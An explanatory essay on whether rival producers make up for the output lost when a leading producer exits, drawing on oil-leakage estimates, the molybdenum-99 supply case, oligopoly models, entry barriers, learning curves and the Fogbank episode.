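# When a leading producer's exit shrinks total output

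## What does it mean for an exit to shrink output?

Most goods come from several producers, and occasionally a large one stops making them. A drug company drops a vaccine, for example, or a government shuts the reactor that made a medical isotope. Sometimes the remaining producers replace all the lost output. In other cases they replace only part of it, or the shortfall lasts for years.

People often assume that if one producer stops, another will supply the same thing. Oil companies say this about oil, a US government agency said it about coal, and some people now say it about the companies that build the most capable AI systems. This is a claim about how much of the lost output others will make and by when, and it can be wrong.

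In the coal case, a court required evidence that other producers would replace the lost output. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases US federal land to mining companies, approved leases that held 2 billion tons of coal and extended the life of two mines with about 20 percent of US production, according to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*. BLM reasoned that refusing the leases would not lower national emissions, because other mines would supply the coal instead. The Tenth Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, rejected this because BLM had offered only its own statements to show that other mines could fill a gap of 230 million tons a year at a comparable price. The judges also called the assumption irrational, since power companies burn less coal when it is more expensive. A government forecast that BLM relied on included a scenario for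 2030 in which delivered coal cost 52 percent more and the country used 16 percent less. The court did not estimate how much of the coal other mines would have replaced. It left that to the agency, and BLM (2018) prepared a new analysis of how refusing the leases might have affected emissions.

### The replacement rate

An exit is a producer's lasting decision to stop making a product. A pause is a stop that the producer means to end. Total output is what all producers together supply over a stated period in a stated market. The replacement rate, R, is the share of the departed producer's lost output that others make up within a stated time. It follows that

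net reduction in total output = the departed producer's output × (1 − R)

Take a market of 100 units a year in which the largest producer makes 40 and then leaves.

| R | Others add | Total output afterwards | Net reduction | Growth required of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | none |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 33% |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 67% |

The last column shows why the size of the departing producer matters. The remaining firms need to grow by about 5 percent to fully replace a firm with 5 units, but by two thirds to replace the firm with 40.

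Climate economists have worked on the same quantity under the name of market leakage. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, asked what happens when someone retires an oil field that would otherwise have kept pumping. Each barrel withdrawn changes world consumption by −1 + L barrels, where L is the leakage rate and plays the part of R. The mechanism runs through the price. With less oil on the market the price rises; other producers then pump more, and buyers use less. How the lost barrel divides between the two responses depends on their relative strength:

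L = η / (η − ε)

Here η is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent, and ε is the elasticity of demand, which is negative because buyers cut back when the price rises. With η = 0.5 and ε = −0.5, L is 0.5. With η = 0.6 and ε = −0.2, it is 0.75. L reaches 1 only if buyers take the same amount at any price, or if other producers can supply unlimited extra amounts at the current price. Prest and colleagues consider both implausible for oil. In their central estimates, retiring a barrel cuts net emissions by 40 to 50 percent of that barrel's emissions.

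That result may not hold for other goods. Patients' demand for a life-saving drug changes much less with price than motorists' demand for fuel, which raises R if somebody can make more of the drug. A plant already running at full capacity adds nothing to η, however high the price goes. When only a few firms produce a good, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, which is the subject of oligopoly theory.

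### How long, in which market, and measured in what?

The same event can have a low or a high R, depending on when it is measured. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 tax reforms to estimate how oil companies respond to production taxes, then simulates a 20-point surcharge imposed only by the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Producers elsewhere offset 16 to 37 percent of the OECD's cut in the first five years and 58 to 82 percent by the end of the century. The offset grows because most of the response comes through exploration, discovery and development, which take years. Existing conventional wells hardly respond to tax changes, though shale wells respond quickly. A tax is milder than an exit, and the figures for later decades come from a model.

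A high R at the end of a long period also does not make up for the output lost earlier. If R climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over five years in the market of 100 units, yearly output returns to normal, but buyers have gone without 100 units in total, a full year's supply. When the harm or benefit of a product depends on the running total, as with carbon dioxide, how R changes over the period matters more than its final value.

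Whether an exit shrinks output also depends on how the market is defined. In October 2016 Canada's NRU reactor ended routine production of molybdenum-99, an isotope that hospitals depend on for medical imaging. Physics World noted that NRU was the only source in North America and that no US project was ready to start, so R was zero at first for production on that continent. But the United States already imported all of its supply, and its hospitals needed to know whether reactors in Europe, South Africa and Australia could send more. The definition of the product matters in the same way. When a power station switches from coal to gas, coal output falls without reducing the supply of electricity.

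The size of the loss also depends on whether we count output or capacity. The National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016) put the world's processing capacity before the Canadian exit at about 15,880 units a week (in "6-day curies", a measure of the radioactivity left after six days). The exit would remove 4,680 of these and leave 11,200, against demand of about 9,000. The remaining producers could therefore, in principle, replace all the lost output at once without replacing any of the lost capacity. The expansions they planned for 2017 came to 4,400 units, or 94 percent of the lost capacity.

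The difference between those two counts was the margin for accidents, and experts disagreed about how much it mattered. The National Academies committee put the likelihood of severe shortages above 50 percent until the expansions were complete, since most of the remaining reactors were over 40 years old and several construction schedules had already slipped. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency had concluded that supply should suffice if producers maintained and scheduled their plants well. NSAC (2016), a US advisory committee on nuclear science, reported both forecasts. The two bodies used much the same capacity figures but disagreed about how far to trust old reactors and new schedules. OECD-NEA (2017) later reported that existing suppliers had added capacity, which is evidence about the schedules but doesn't show how the system would have coped with a long outage.

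Units of output can also differ in quality. Oil from Canada's tar sands causes life-cycle emissions of about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per barrel. Prest and colleagues estimate that withdrawing one such barrel cuts emissions by 350 kilograms if the replacement comes from oil fields worldwide, but by 280 if it comes from other tar sands, even though the number of replacement barrels is the same.

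The natural way to measure an exit's effect on a product that does not exist yet is by how long it delays the product, since there are no units to count. If the leading firm would have finished a new kind of drug in 2030 and its nearest rival in 2032, the leader's exit delays the drug by two years, even if the rival later sells every dose the leader would have sold. If both firms would have finished at the same time, the exit causes no delay. The leader's current market share is not enough to determine which case applies.

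### Closing, selling, dropping a product and pausing

A company can exit by scrapping a plant or by selling it. Scrapping the plant removes its capacity. If the company instead sells it to a buyer who runs it at the same rate, R is 1 from the first day, even though no rival has built anything. The effect of a sale therefore depends on what the buyer intends to do with the plant. Prest and colleagues describe proposals for funds that would buy oil wells and coal-fired power stations in order to retire them.

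A firm may also leave one stage of a business while the stage that determines total output continues. The parties disputed this point in *Shell plc v Milieudefensie* (2024) in the Hague Court of Appeal, where an environmental group sought an order for Shell to cut its emissions, including those from its customers' use of its fuels, by 45 percent. About two thirds of those customer emissions came from oil and gas that Shell resold from other producers. Shell could obey such an order by reselling less, and another trader would then deliver the same fuel. Shell's expert said that when Enron, a large energy trader, went bankrupt in 2001, the effect on the spot oil market lasted only a few months. The group's experts answered with research on production, arguing that if the United States stopped issuing new extraction licences, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 times the cut in production,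 which corresponds to an R between 0.4 and 0.8.

Both sides could be right, because they were describing exits from different activities. The judges made this distinction when they observed that other firms make up for a limit on one company's sales more easily than a limit on production, which was one of their grounds for dismissing the claim. They rejected as too speculative the further argument that an order against Shell would make other oil investors more cautious. In principle, such an effect could lead the remaining producers to cut back too, which would make R negative.

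Dropping a product differs from other kinds of exit because the firm may keep its plant, staff and licence, and so can change its mind. The Canadian reactor stopped in stages, which made its exit partly reversible at first. It ended routine isotope production in October 2016 but was to keep running until March 2018, with its processing lines staffed and on standby in case of a world shortage that nobody could relieve by other means.

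A pause leaves even more in place, and how rivals respond depends on how long they expect it to last. Few will build a factory to fill a gap that may close before the factory opens. Draft guidance on drug shortages from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) distinguishes a permanent discontinuance from an interruption, and does not count a stop for routine maintenance if the maker expects to resume soon. Makers have to report only the effect on their own supply, regardless of their market share or number of competitors. Their notices therefore cover the departed producer's output, which is the first term of the formula, but not R.

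### What would output have been without the exit?

R compares what happened with what would have happened had the producer stayed, which nobody observes. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more in response, no record connects the two. Estimating R by comparing total output before and after the exit can go wrong in several ways, some making the estimate too high and others too low.

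The most common problem is falling demand. In the market of 100, suppose demand was falling, so that without the exit the leader would still have made 40 units but the others only 45 instead of 60. The leader leaves and the others make 75. Total output has fallen from 100 to 75, which suggests an R of 0.375. But output would have fallen to 85 without the exit, so the exit removed only 10 units and the true R is 0.75. Someone who looks for shortages instead of counting units may make the opposite error and overestimate replacement, because weak demand can also prevent a shortage. US demand for molybdenum-99 had been declining for a decade when the Canadian reactor withdrew, according to AuntMinnie's *Report warns of shortages to Mo99 supply in US*, so the absence of a shortage would not by itself have shown that others had filled the gap.

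Stocks can keep sales steady for a while after production falls. If factories cut production from 100 units a year to 60 and warehouses hold another 40, buyers can still receive 100 in the first year. Sales figures will then suggest that other producers have replaced all the lost output when they have replaced none of it. Sales of the isotope reflect production more closely than in most cases here, because it decays within days and nobody can store it.

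A shock that hits every producer is harder to account for. Suppose a new safety rule cuts the remaining producers' output by 15 units in the same year that they add 5 in response to the exit. Their output drops from 60 to 50, and the naive calculation gives an R of −0.25 when the true figure is 0.125. The isotope market risked a similar problem because, just as the Canadian supply ended, two European suppliers were converting their plants to a different grade of uranium and the Australian supplier was starting up a new facility. A shortage in 2017 could have had any of these causes.

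The departing producer may also have been close to shutting down anyway. Prest and colleagues restrict their formula to fields that still cover their costs, because retiring a field that was about to close has no effect. It is similarly unclear how much an old plant with a record of breakdowns would have produced if it had stayed open.

Researchers get around these problems where they can find a comparison. Ahlvik and colleagues compared the same oil companies' activity, over two decades, in countries that changed their taxes and countries that did not. The exit of a leading producer usually offers no such comparison because it is one event in one market, often in a bad year. Estimates of R for such exits are therefore rough and rely on knowledge of what the remaining producers were physically able to do.

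### Conditions that may decide the replacement rate

- Concentration, the degree to which few producers account for most of total output, may limit how many rivals are left to respond.
- Those rivals may or may not have spare capacity, meaning output that existing plants could add without new construction.
- Newcomers may face entry barriers, which are costs or obstacles that established producers do not, or no longer, face.
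- Expansion or entry may require sunk costs, spending that a firm cannot recover if it later leaves.
- Production may depend on tacit know-how, the skill of people and teams that documents do not fully convey.
- The lead time, from the decision to expand or enter until usable output arrives, may be weeks or many years.
- Asset transfer may carry the departed producer's plant, licences, staff or inputs to another producer.

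## What does oligopoly theory predict when one of a few firms leaves?

The leakage formula for oil treats each producer as too small to affect the price. A small producer sells every unit it can make for less than the going price. A firm with a third of the market stops expanding sooner, because expanding lowers the price of all its units, including those it already sells. Economists call a market with only a few such firms an oligopoly. When one of them leaves, the others may not replace all of its output even though they could, because doing so would lower the price.

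When one of a few firms leaves, how much of its lost output the remaining firms replace depends on how they compete. In the model that the French economist Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm chooses how much to make, given what the others make, and the price depends on the total. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that firms choose prices, not quantities. The two models predict quite different effects from an exit.

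### Firms that choose quantities

Suppose that the price falls in a straight line as total output rises, P = a − bQ, and that firm i can make any number of units at a constant cost of c_i each. If it makes one more unit, it gains P − c_i on that unit but loses b on each of the q_i units it already sells. It stops expanding where the gain equals the loss:

q_i = (P − c_i) / b

In equilibrium this holds for every firm at once, so none of them wants to change its quantity. Adding up the condition over n firms gives the total:

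Q = (n × a − sum of the firms' unit costs) / ((n + 1) × b)

*Oligopoly Games under Asymmetric Costs and an Application to Energy Production* (Ledvina and Sircar, 2011) gives this formula for firms with unequal costs.

Now suppose that firm k leaves and the price rises by d as a result. By the first condition, each of the n − 1 remaining firms makes d/b more. Total output must be d/b lower, since that is what raises the price by d. The lost output q_k therefore equals the others' additions, (n − 1) × d/b, plus the net fall, d/b, which comes to n × d/b. So

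fall in total output = q_k / n

R = 1 − 1/n

R does not depend on costs or on the size of the firm that left, but the loss of output is proportional to that firm's size. If all n firms are equal, the one that left made 1/n of the total, and total output falls by 1/n². That is 25 percent with two firms, 11 percent with three and 4 percent with five.

In a hypothetical market, the price is 100 − Q, where Q is total output. The leader makes each unit at a cost of 10, and its two rivals make theirs at 40.

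| | Leader | Each rival | Total output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exit | 37.5 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| After it, rivals free to expand | none | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| After it, rivals limited to 10 each | none | 10 | 20 | 80 |

The leader's exit removes 37.5 units. If the rivals can expand freely, they add 25, so total output falls by 12.5 and R is two thirds, as the formula predicts for three firms. The rivals could make more at the same unit cost of 40, and at a price of 60 each extra unit would sell for well above that. Each rival stops at 20 units because making another would lower the price, and the revenue lost on the 20 it already sells would cancel the profit on the extra unit.

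The formula also assumes that small firms can grow by any multiple. Here, each rival has to increase its output by 167 percent without its unit cost rising. If neither can make more than 10 units, they add 5 between them, R drops to 0.13 and total output falls by 62 percent. This limit had no effect before the leader's exit, when each rival wanted to make only 7.5 units, so an observer at that time would have seen rivals with spare capacity.

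Idle firms with higher costs can raise R by starting production. In Ledvina and Sircar's version of the model, a firm produces only if its unit cost is below the price that would prevail without it. Suppose a fourth firm has a plant but a unit cost of 55, so it stays idle at the original price of 47.5. Without the leader the price would be 60, so the fourth firm starts up and makes 3.75 units, while the two rivals make 18.75 each. Total output is then 41.25 instead of 40, and R is 0.70. The gain is small because the fourth firm's output lowers the price, which leads the rivals to make slightly less than they would without it.

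Ledvina and Sircar apply the same reasoning to an oil producer that gradually runs out. Nine producers of renewable energy, each with a slightly higher cost than the one before, start up one at a time as the price reaches their costs. In units where the highest price anyone would pay is 1, the first starts up when the price is 0.51 and total output is 0.49. When the oil is gone, all nine are producing, but by the formula above total output is only about 0.41. That is about a sixth less than when the first one started up, because each of them costs more to run than the oil did.

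### When newcomers can enter

The example so far has included only firms that already have plants. After the exit, each rival earns 400 (20 units at a margin of 20), up from 56.25, and such profits attract new firms. Suppose anyone can start a firm with a unit cost of 40 by paying a fixed entry cost. According to the textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance*, firms keep entering as long as the next entrant's profit, after the price has adjusted to its arrival, covers the entry cost.

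| Entry cost | Newcomers | Each firm's output | Total output | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 225 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 144 to 225 | 1 | 15 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 100 to 144 | 2 | 12 | 48 | 0.88 |
| 73 to 100 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 0.93 |
| 56 to 73 | 4 | 8.6 | 51.4 | 0.97 |
| 44 to 56 | 5 | 7.5 | 52.5 | 1 |

If entry costs 50, five newcomers enter and total output returns exactly to its level before the leader left. None of them would have entered while the leader was there, because a single newcomer would have earned only 36. If entry costs more than 225, nobody enters and output stays at 40.

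The return to 52.5 is an example of a general result. Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2009) prove in *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry* that with free entry, a change to some of the firms leaves the total unchanged in the long run. They state this for firms that stay in the market, for example after a tax or a merger, and note that it extends to a firm that is inactive before or after the change, which covers an exit.

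A newcomer's profit depends on the other firms only through total output, and it falls as total output rises. Firms enter until that profit just equals the entry cost, which happens at one particular level of total output. In the example, a firm with a unit cost of 40 earns (P − 40)², so entry stops when the price is 40 plus the square root of the entry cost. That price doesn't depend on the leader's cost or output, so the leader's presence affects how many other firms the market can support, but not total output.

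For this to hold, firms of the same type as the newcomers must be just breaking even both before and after the exit. At an entry cost of 50 the example comes close, because the two rivals have the same unit cost as the newcomers and earned 56.25 each while the leader was there. At an entry cost of 200 it does not come close, because no firm with a unit cost of 40 could have recovered 200 while competing with the leader. The two rivals must have entered when entry was cheaper. The leader kept the price below the level at which anyone would enter, and after its exit the price has to rise to that level before a newcomer arrives. Free entry therefore protects total output in markets that newcomers were already joining or about to join, but much less where the leader was so efficient that nobody tried to enter.

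Anderson and colleagues also show that when some newcomers can enter more cheaply than others, total output rises if an established firm becomes more aggressive, meaning that it produces more at any given total. An exit lowers total output, because each further newcomer needs a higher price than the last. Suppose that entry would cost the first newcomer in the example 50, the second 100 and the third 150. The first two enter, the third stays out because it would earn only 100, and total output stops at 48.

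Two other assumptions matter less here. The first is that profits don't affect buyers' incomes. If the leader's profits went to people who also bought the product, its exit would make them poorer and reduce demand, though for most products this effect is probably small. The second is that the number of firms can be a fraction. With whole firms, total output can be slightly above or below its old level. For example, at an entry cost of 40, six newcomers enter and output rises to 53.3. A later paper, *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019), avoids this problem by replacing the newcomers with a large number of very small firms, and total output again stays the same.

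Limits on the rivals' capacity make entry more attractive. If the rivals can expand freely, a newcomer would earn 225, so nobody enters at an entry cost of 300. If the rivals are stuck at 10 units each, a newcomer can make 20 units and earn 400, so one enters and total output recovers from 20 to 40. Total output is then the same as it would be without the capacity limit, although buyers get less until the newcomer's plant is running.

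The free-entry result applies to a pause only if the pause lasts long enough for newcomers to recover their entry costs. If the leader came back after five firms had entered, the price would drop to 43.3 and each newcomer's profit would fall from 56 to 11, less than the 50 it had spent to enter.

### Firms that compete on price

In Bertrand's model, each firm announces a price and buyers go to the cheapest. If two firms share the lowest cost, each undercuts the other until the price equals that cost. If one firm has a lower cost than all the others, Ledvina and Sircar show that it charges the second-lowest cost in the market or its monopoly price, whichever is lower.

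In the example, the leader would charge 55 if it were alone. The rivals could undercut that, so it charges just under 40 and supplies the whole market, about 60 units. After it leaves, competition between the two rivals keeps the price at 40 and total output at 60, so R is 1 even though no new firm has entered.

If only one rival remains, however, it has no competitor, so it charges its monopoly price of 70 and sells 30 units, which halves total output. If two rivals remain, with costs of 40 and 50, the lower-cost firm charges 50 and total output falls to 50. In this model, the fall in output depends on how close the costs of the two cheapest remaining firms are, and a third or fourth firm makes no difference.

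With two rivals left in the same market, quantity competition therefore predicts that output falls by 24 percent, while price competition predicts no fall. Ledvina and Sircar note that most firms appear to set prices, but that many economists still think Cournot's model gives more realistic results. One reason is that the price model requires two rivals that sold nothing before the exit to supply 60 units after it, and firms with no sales would hardly have paid for that much capacity. Kreps and Scheinkman, whom Ledvina and Sircar cite, showed that price competition can lead to Cournot's quantities when firms must choose their capacity before they set prices.

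The price model fits an exit best where firms can expand quickly and cheaply, as in the fuel reselling that the Hague court considered in the Shell case. Where output requires plants that take years to build, the limited-rivals row of the first table is a better guide to the early years, and Cournot's result is a better guide to the later ones.

### When the formula fails

The formula R = 1 − 1/n assumes a straight demand curve, along which buyers become more sensitive to further price rises as the price goes up. This restrains the remaining firms. Suppose instead that buyers always cut their purchases by about 2 percent when the price rises by 1 percent, as they do if they buy 144,000/P² units at price P. Two equal firms with a unit cost of 30 then charge 40 and sell 45 units each. If one leaves, the other raises its price to 60 and sells only 40 units. Total output falls by 50 units, more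 than the 45 the leaver made, so R is about −0.11, even though the remaining firm could have produced any amount at the old unit cost.

Economies of scale can instead cause total output to rise when a firm exits. Anderson and colleagues show that a firm at most fully offsets a change in the others' output, provided that the cost of each additional unit does not fall faster than the price as output rises. If it does fall faster, the remaining firms can more than replace the lost output. *On the Effects of Entry in Cournot Markets* (Amir and Lambson, 2000) gives general conditions under which the price rises with the number of firms, so that fewer firms produce more in total.

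This can happen if, for example, the price is still 100 − Q but two equal firms each have a cost of 80 for the first unit, which falls by 1.5 with every further unit. Each firm makes 13.3 units at an average cost of 70, so total output is 26.7. If one leaves, the other expands to 40 units, its average cost falls to 50, and R is 2. However, the two-firm equilibrium was unstable. If either firm had made one more unit, the other would have wanted to make two fewer, and the market would have tended towards a single firm even without an exit. Scale economies this strong are therefore unlikely in a market where several firms have competed for years. Weaker ones are more plausible, and they raise R without taking it above 1.

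The remaining firms may also collude. If the two rivals in the main example agree to act as one, they make 15 units each instead of 20, the price is 70 and R falls from 0.67 to 0.40. Each earns 450 instead of 400. Either could earn 506 for a while by cheating and making 22.5 units, so the agreement lasts only if both care enough about future profits. An exit can make collusion easier because there are fewer firms to bring into an agreement and to watch. In this example, it also removes the low-cost firm, which had the least reason to join. But the higher price makes entry more attractive, so collusion is most likely to hold output down where entry is difficult.

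Finally, the products may not be identical. A patient who reacts badly to one drug may have no use for another company's version. Let g measure how closely the products compete: it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if sales of one have no effect on the price of another. Ledvina and Sircar's formula for quantity competition between differentiated products then implies

R = (n − 1)g / (2 + (n − 2)g)

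When g = 1, R is again 1 − 1/n, and when g = 0, nothing replaces the lost output. With three firms and g = 0.5, R is 0.40. With these values and the costs in the main example, total output falls from 70 to 48 when the leader leaves. The drop in units understates what buyers lose, because some of them now have to use a product they had previously turned down.

### Why a merger is not an exit

A merger also reduces the number of firms by one, and economists have studied mergers far more than exits. But the merged company keeps both partners' plants and can move production to the one with lower costs. If the leader in the example merges with one of the rivals, the new company makes everything at a cost of 10. It produces 40 units, the other rival produces 10, and total output falls from 52.5 to 50, the same as if the high-cost partner had left. If the leader left instead, output would fall five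 times as much.

Capacity limits widen the difference. If each rival can make at most 10 units, total output is still 50 after the merger, but only 20 after the leader's exit.

Mergers and exits also have different motives. A merger has to be profitable for the firms involved, and in Cournot's model it often is not. If the two rivals merge, they cut their combined output from 15 units to 10, but their combined profit falls from 112.5 to 100 because the leader expands from 37.5 to 40 units and takes part of the benefit of the higher price. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) identified this problem, and Anderson and colleagues recount that mergers in such a market are profitable only if they include a large enough share of the firms. In practice, companies also merge to cut costs, and lower costs tend to raise output. A firm that leaves because of a lawsuit, an accident or its owners' principles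 removes its output whether or not anyone profits. Evidence that mergers have little effect on total output is therefore weak evidence about the effect of exits.

The comparison is more useful for an exit by sale. If the leader sells its plant to a rival instead of an outsider, the result is the same as a merger. Total output is 50, and R is 0.93 rather than 1.

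## What stops rivals and newcomers from filling the gap?

In the hypothetical market above, rivals could usually expand as much as they liked at a constant cost, and newcomers could enter by paying a known fee. Real producers also need permission to sell, a plant, people who can run it and a price that makes production worthwhile. If any of these is missing, the replacement rate can fall well below what Cournot's model predicts.

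### Entry barriers

Economists have long disagreed about what an entry barrier is. Joe Bain measured barriers by how far established firms could keep prices above the lowest average cost in the long run without attracting newcomers. George Stigler defined a barrier as a cost of producing that newcomers must bear and established firms do not.

The two definitions differ on whether an expensive factory that every firm needs is a barrier to entry. It isn't one under Stigler's definition if the established firms also paid for theirs, but it can be under Bain's, because a newcomer's own output lowers the price and may leave it too little profit to cover the factory's cost. This is why nobody replaced the leader in the hypothetical market when entry cost more than 225.

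Bain's approach is more useful for predicting what follows an exit, so the definition used here includes costs that established producers no longer face. The economist Dennis Carlton would skip the definitions in antitrust cases and ask how the industry will behave over the next several years, according to a paper for the US competition regulator (FTC 2005).

Licences and approvals are barriers under either definition if newcomers need them and established firms never did. More often, established firms needed them too but got them long ago. A newcomer may have to finish its plant before a regulator can inspect it, then pay for the plant and staff for months or years without selling anything. At 10 percent annual interest, a plant that costs 300 to build and waits two years for approval has cost 363, including interest, by the time it opens. An established rival may also need approval for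 a new production line, but it can keep selling from its old ones while it waits.

Other entry costs depend on what rivals spend. In some industries, firms compete mainly by spending on research, advertising or quality before they sell anything. John Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost because the firms themselves choose how much to spend. A better product wins more revenue in a larger market, so firms spend more as the market grows, and a newcomer has to match them.

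Suppose buyers spend a fixed total, S, whatever the price. If n identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each earns S/n² before entry costs. If entry always costs 100, a market of 900 supports three firms and a market of 3,600 supports six. Now suppose firms also choose their quality, and each 1 percent improvement raises the cost of developing the product by about 2.7 percent. In a basic version of Sutton's model, the market then supports three firms at any size, and each spends S/9 on development.

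| Buyers' spending | Firms if entry always costs 100 | Output lost if one leaves | Firms if they compete on quality | Entry cost for each | Output lost if one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3 | 25% | 3 | 100 | 25% |
| 3,600 | 6 | 4% | 3 | 400 | 25% |
| 14,400 | 12 | 0.8% | 3 | 1,600 | 25% |

These losses occur before any newcomer enters and while the remaining firms' quality is unchanged. If the cost of entry is constant, market growth makes any single firm's exit less important. If firms compete on quality, growth doesn't have this effect, and it also makes the missing firm more expensive to replace.

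Commercial aircraft production has some of these features. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* describes an industry with massive entry costs and, at the time of writing, only two firms, which competed fiercely by tailoring aircraft to their customers. Boeing had built roughly 1,000 of its 747s, in more than 25 types. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, though other causes, such as the advantages of experience, could also have kept the number of firms low.

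### Why firms wait before they build

A firm may put off building a plant even if it expects the plant to be profitable. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained this by comparing an investment with a financial option. If the firm builds now, it gives up the chance to decide later, when it will know more, and that chance is valuable if the firm cannot get its money back.

A hypothetical plant costs 1,000, has no resale value, and makes 10 units a year indefinitely at a running cost of 40 each. At 10 percent interest, the capital costs 100 a year, or 10 per unit, so the average cost is 50. Each unit now sells for 55. After a year the price will rise or fall by 12, with equal probability, and stay there.

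If the firm builds now, its expected gain is 500. If it waits a year, it can build only if the price has risen to 67, when the plant will be worth 1,700 more than it costs. Its expected gain from waiting is half of 1,700, discounted by a year, or about 773, so it does better to wait. Waiting lets it avoid building a plant that loses 700 if the price falls to 43.

Building immediately is as good as waiting only when today's price reaches 60, a fifth above average cost. If the price could move by 24 instead of 12, the threshold would be 70. If the firm could resell the plant for the full 1,000, it would build at any price above 50. The delay therefore requires both uncertainty and a sunk cost.

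After a leading producer exits, much of the uncertainty for rivals and newcomers may be about whether it will come back. A leader that keeps its plant ready to restart can therefore delay its replacement while producing nothing.

The example assumes, however, that the opportunity will still be there next year. If several firms are considering entry, one that waits may lose its place to another. In *Entry, Exit, and Imperfect Competition in the Long Run*, Amir and Lambson construct a market in which demand moves between low, medium and high. When it rises from low to medium, three firms join the two already there, although each of the five then loses 0.22 per period. The newcomers enter because they expect to earn 0.78 per period when demand is high, and if they waited until then, other firms would have taken their places. Competition to enter can therefore shorten or eliminate the wait.

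Sunk costs also discourage established firms from leaving. In another of Amir and Lambson's examples, demand is high or low in each period with equal probability, and a firm that leaves recovers 1.35. They compare two entry costs:

| Entry cost | Unrecoverable part | Firms when demand is high | Firms when demand is low | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.04 | 4 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1.65 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 | 1.125 |

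With the higher entry cost, fewer firms enter in good times, but none leaves in bad times. The average number of firms is 3 instead of 2.5, and average output is also higher. High sunk costs therefore do not necessarily mean few producers or low output.

But this reply concerns firms that leave because demand is weak. Suppose instead that a lawsuit or its owners' principles force a firm out while demand is low. Using the same numbers, a newcomer to the market with low sunk costs can expect to earn 2.10 by replacing the only remaining firm at a cost of 1.39, so it enters at once. In the market with high sunk costs, replacing one of the three firms would bring in 1.47 and cost 1.65, so nobody enters until demand recovers and the expected earnings rise to 1.66. High sunk costs make exits rarer, but the gap tends to last longer when one happens.

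### Know-how

A firm can have the money, the permits and the plant and still produce little, because its people have not yet learned the work. Aircraft manufacturers noticed long ago that each plane took less labour than the one before. The usual formula for this learning curve is

L = A × E^θ

where L is the labour needed for one plane, E is the firm's experience, measured by past output, A is a constant and θ is a negative number. Each doubling of experience cuts the labour by 1 − 2^θ, which engineers traditionally put at about 20 percent.

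Benkard tested this on the L-1011 airliner, of which Lockheed made 250 between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about one sixth of what the first took. Labour then rose to a second peak at the 181st plane in March 1980, although under the ordinary formula it should have kept falling.

Benkard's explanation was that the firm was forgetting. Lockheed's output varied from 4 to 42 planes a year, and when it laid people off it often could not get the same workers back. Benkard therefore let experience decay:

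experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + last month's output

At that rate, a firm keeps 61 percent of the experience it has at the start of a year through to the end. Adding this one parameter cut the model's squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9. Benkard also tested other explanations, including a strike in late 1977 and the burden of making several product models at once, but they fitted the data less well.

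The estimate gives a rough idea of what a complete halt would do. Benkard found that doubling experience cut labour by 35 to 40 percent, which implies the following:

| Length of halt | Experience left | Labour for the next plane, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | about 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.8 to 2.1 times |
| 5 years | 9% | 4.6 to 6.1 times |

After five years the firm would have lost almost everything it had learned. Lockheed never stopped production completely in the years studied, so the estimates for longer halts extrapolate well beyond the data. The rate of forgetting may also be unusually high, because under Lockheed's union contract, filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into new jobs, and each then needed training. Benkard notes that learning in chemicals and semiconductors comes mainly from engineers adjusting the process, and such learning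 might last longer. However, an earlier study of wartime shipbuilding found even faster forgetting.

By the same formula, experience at a steady rate of output settles at 25 times monthly production, so an existing rival that permanently doubles its output eventually has twice the experience. It then needs 35 to 40 percent less labour per plane, which raises R. The difficulty comes early, while new workers are still learning, and a newcomer starts with almost no experience.

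Some know-how is also tacit, so a newcomer cannot learn it from documents alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if a generation of weapon designers retired without training successors, the bomb would in an important sense have been uninvented, and later designers would have to reinvent much of it.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how long it took to copy the first bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken without a design to copy. Britain also took longer than the original project, although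 several British scientists had worked on it.

These times reflect more than a lack of tacit know-how, since making plutonium in a country ruined by war was a huge task. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that a team willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. The lack of tacit know-how therefore matters most when buyers need the same quality as before.

### Fogbank

The United States had to relearn how to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that it uses in some nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank in 2000 to refurbish one type, the W76. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the experienced staff had left, and the production plant had closed in the 1990s, leaving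 only a small pilot plant.

NNSA built a new plant, but in March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The difficulties cost $69 million, including $22 million to fix production and $23 million to develop an alternative material.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* draws on a 2009 article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory about how staff used historical documents to reconstruct the process for making Fogbank. One fault was that the new material was purer than the old, and the warhead needed the impurity. The documents had evidently not made this clear, and the staff had to change the process to put the impurity back.

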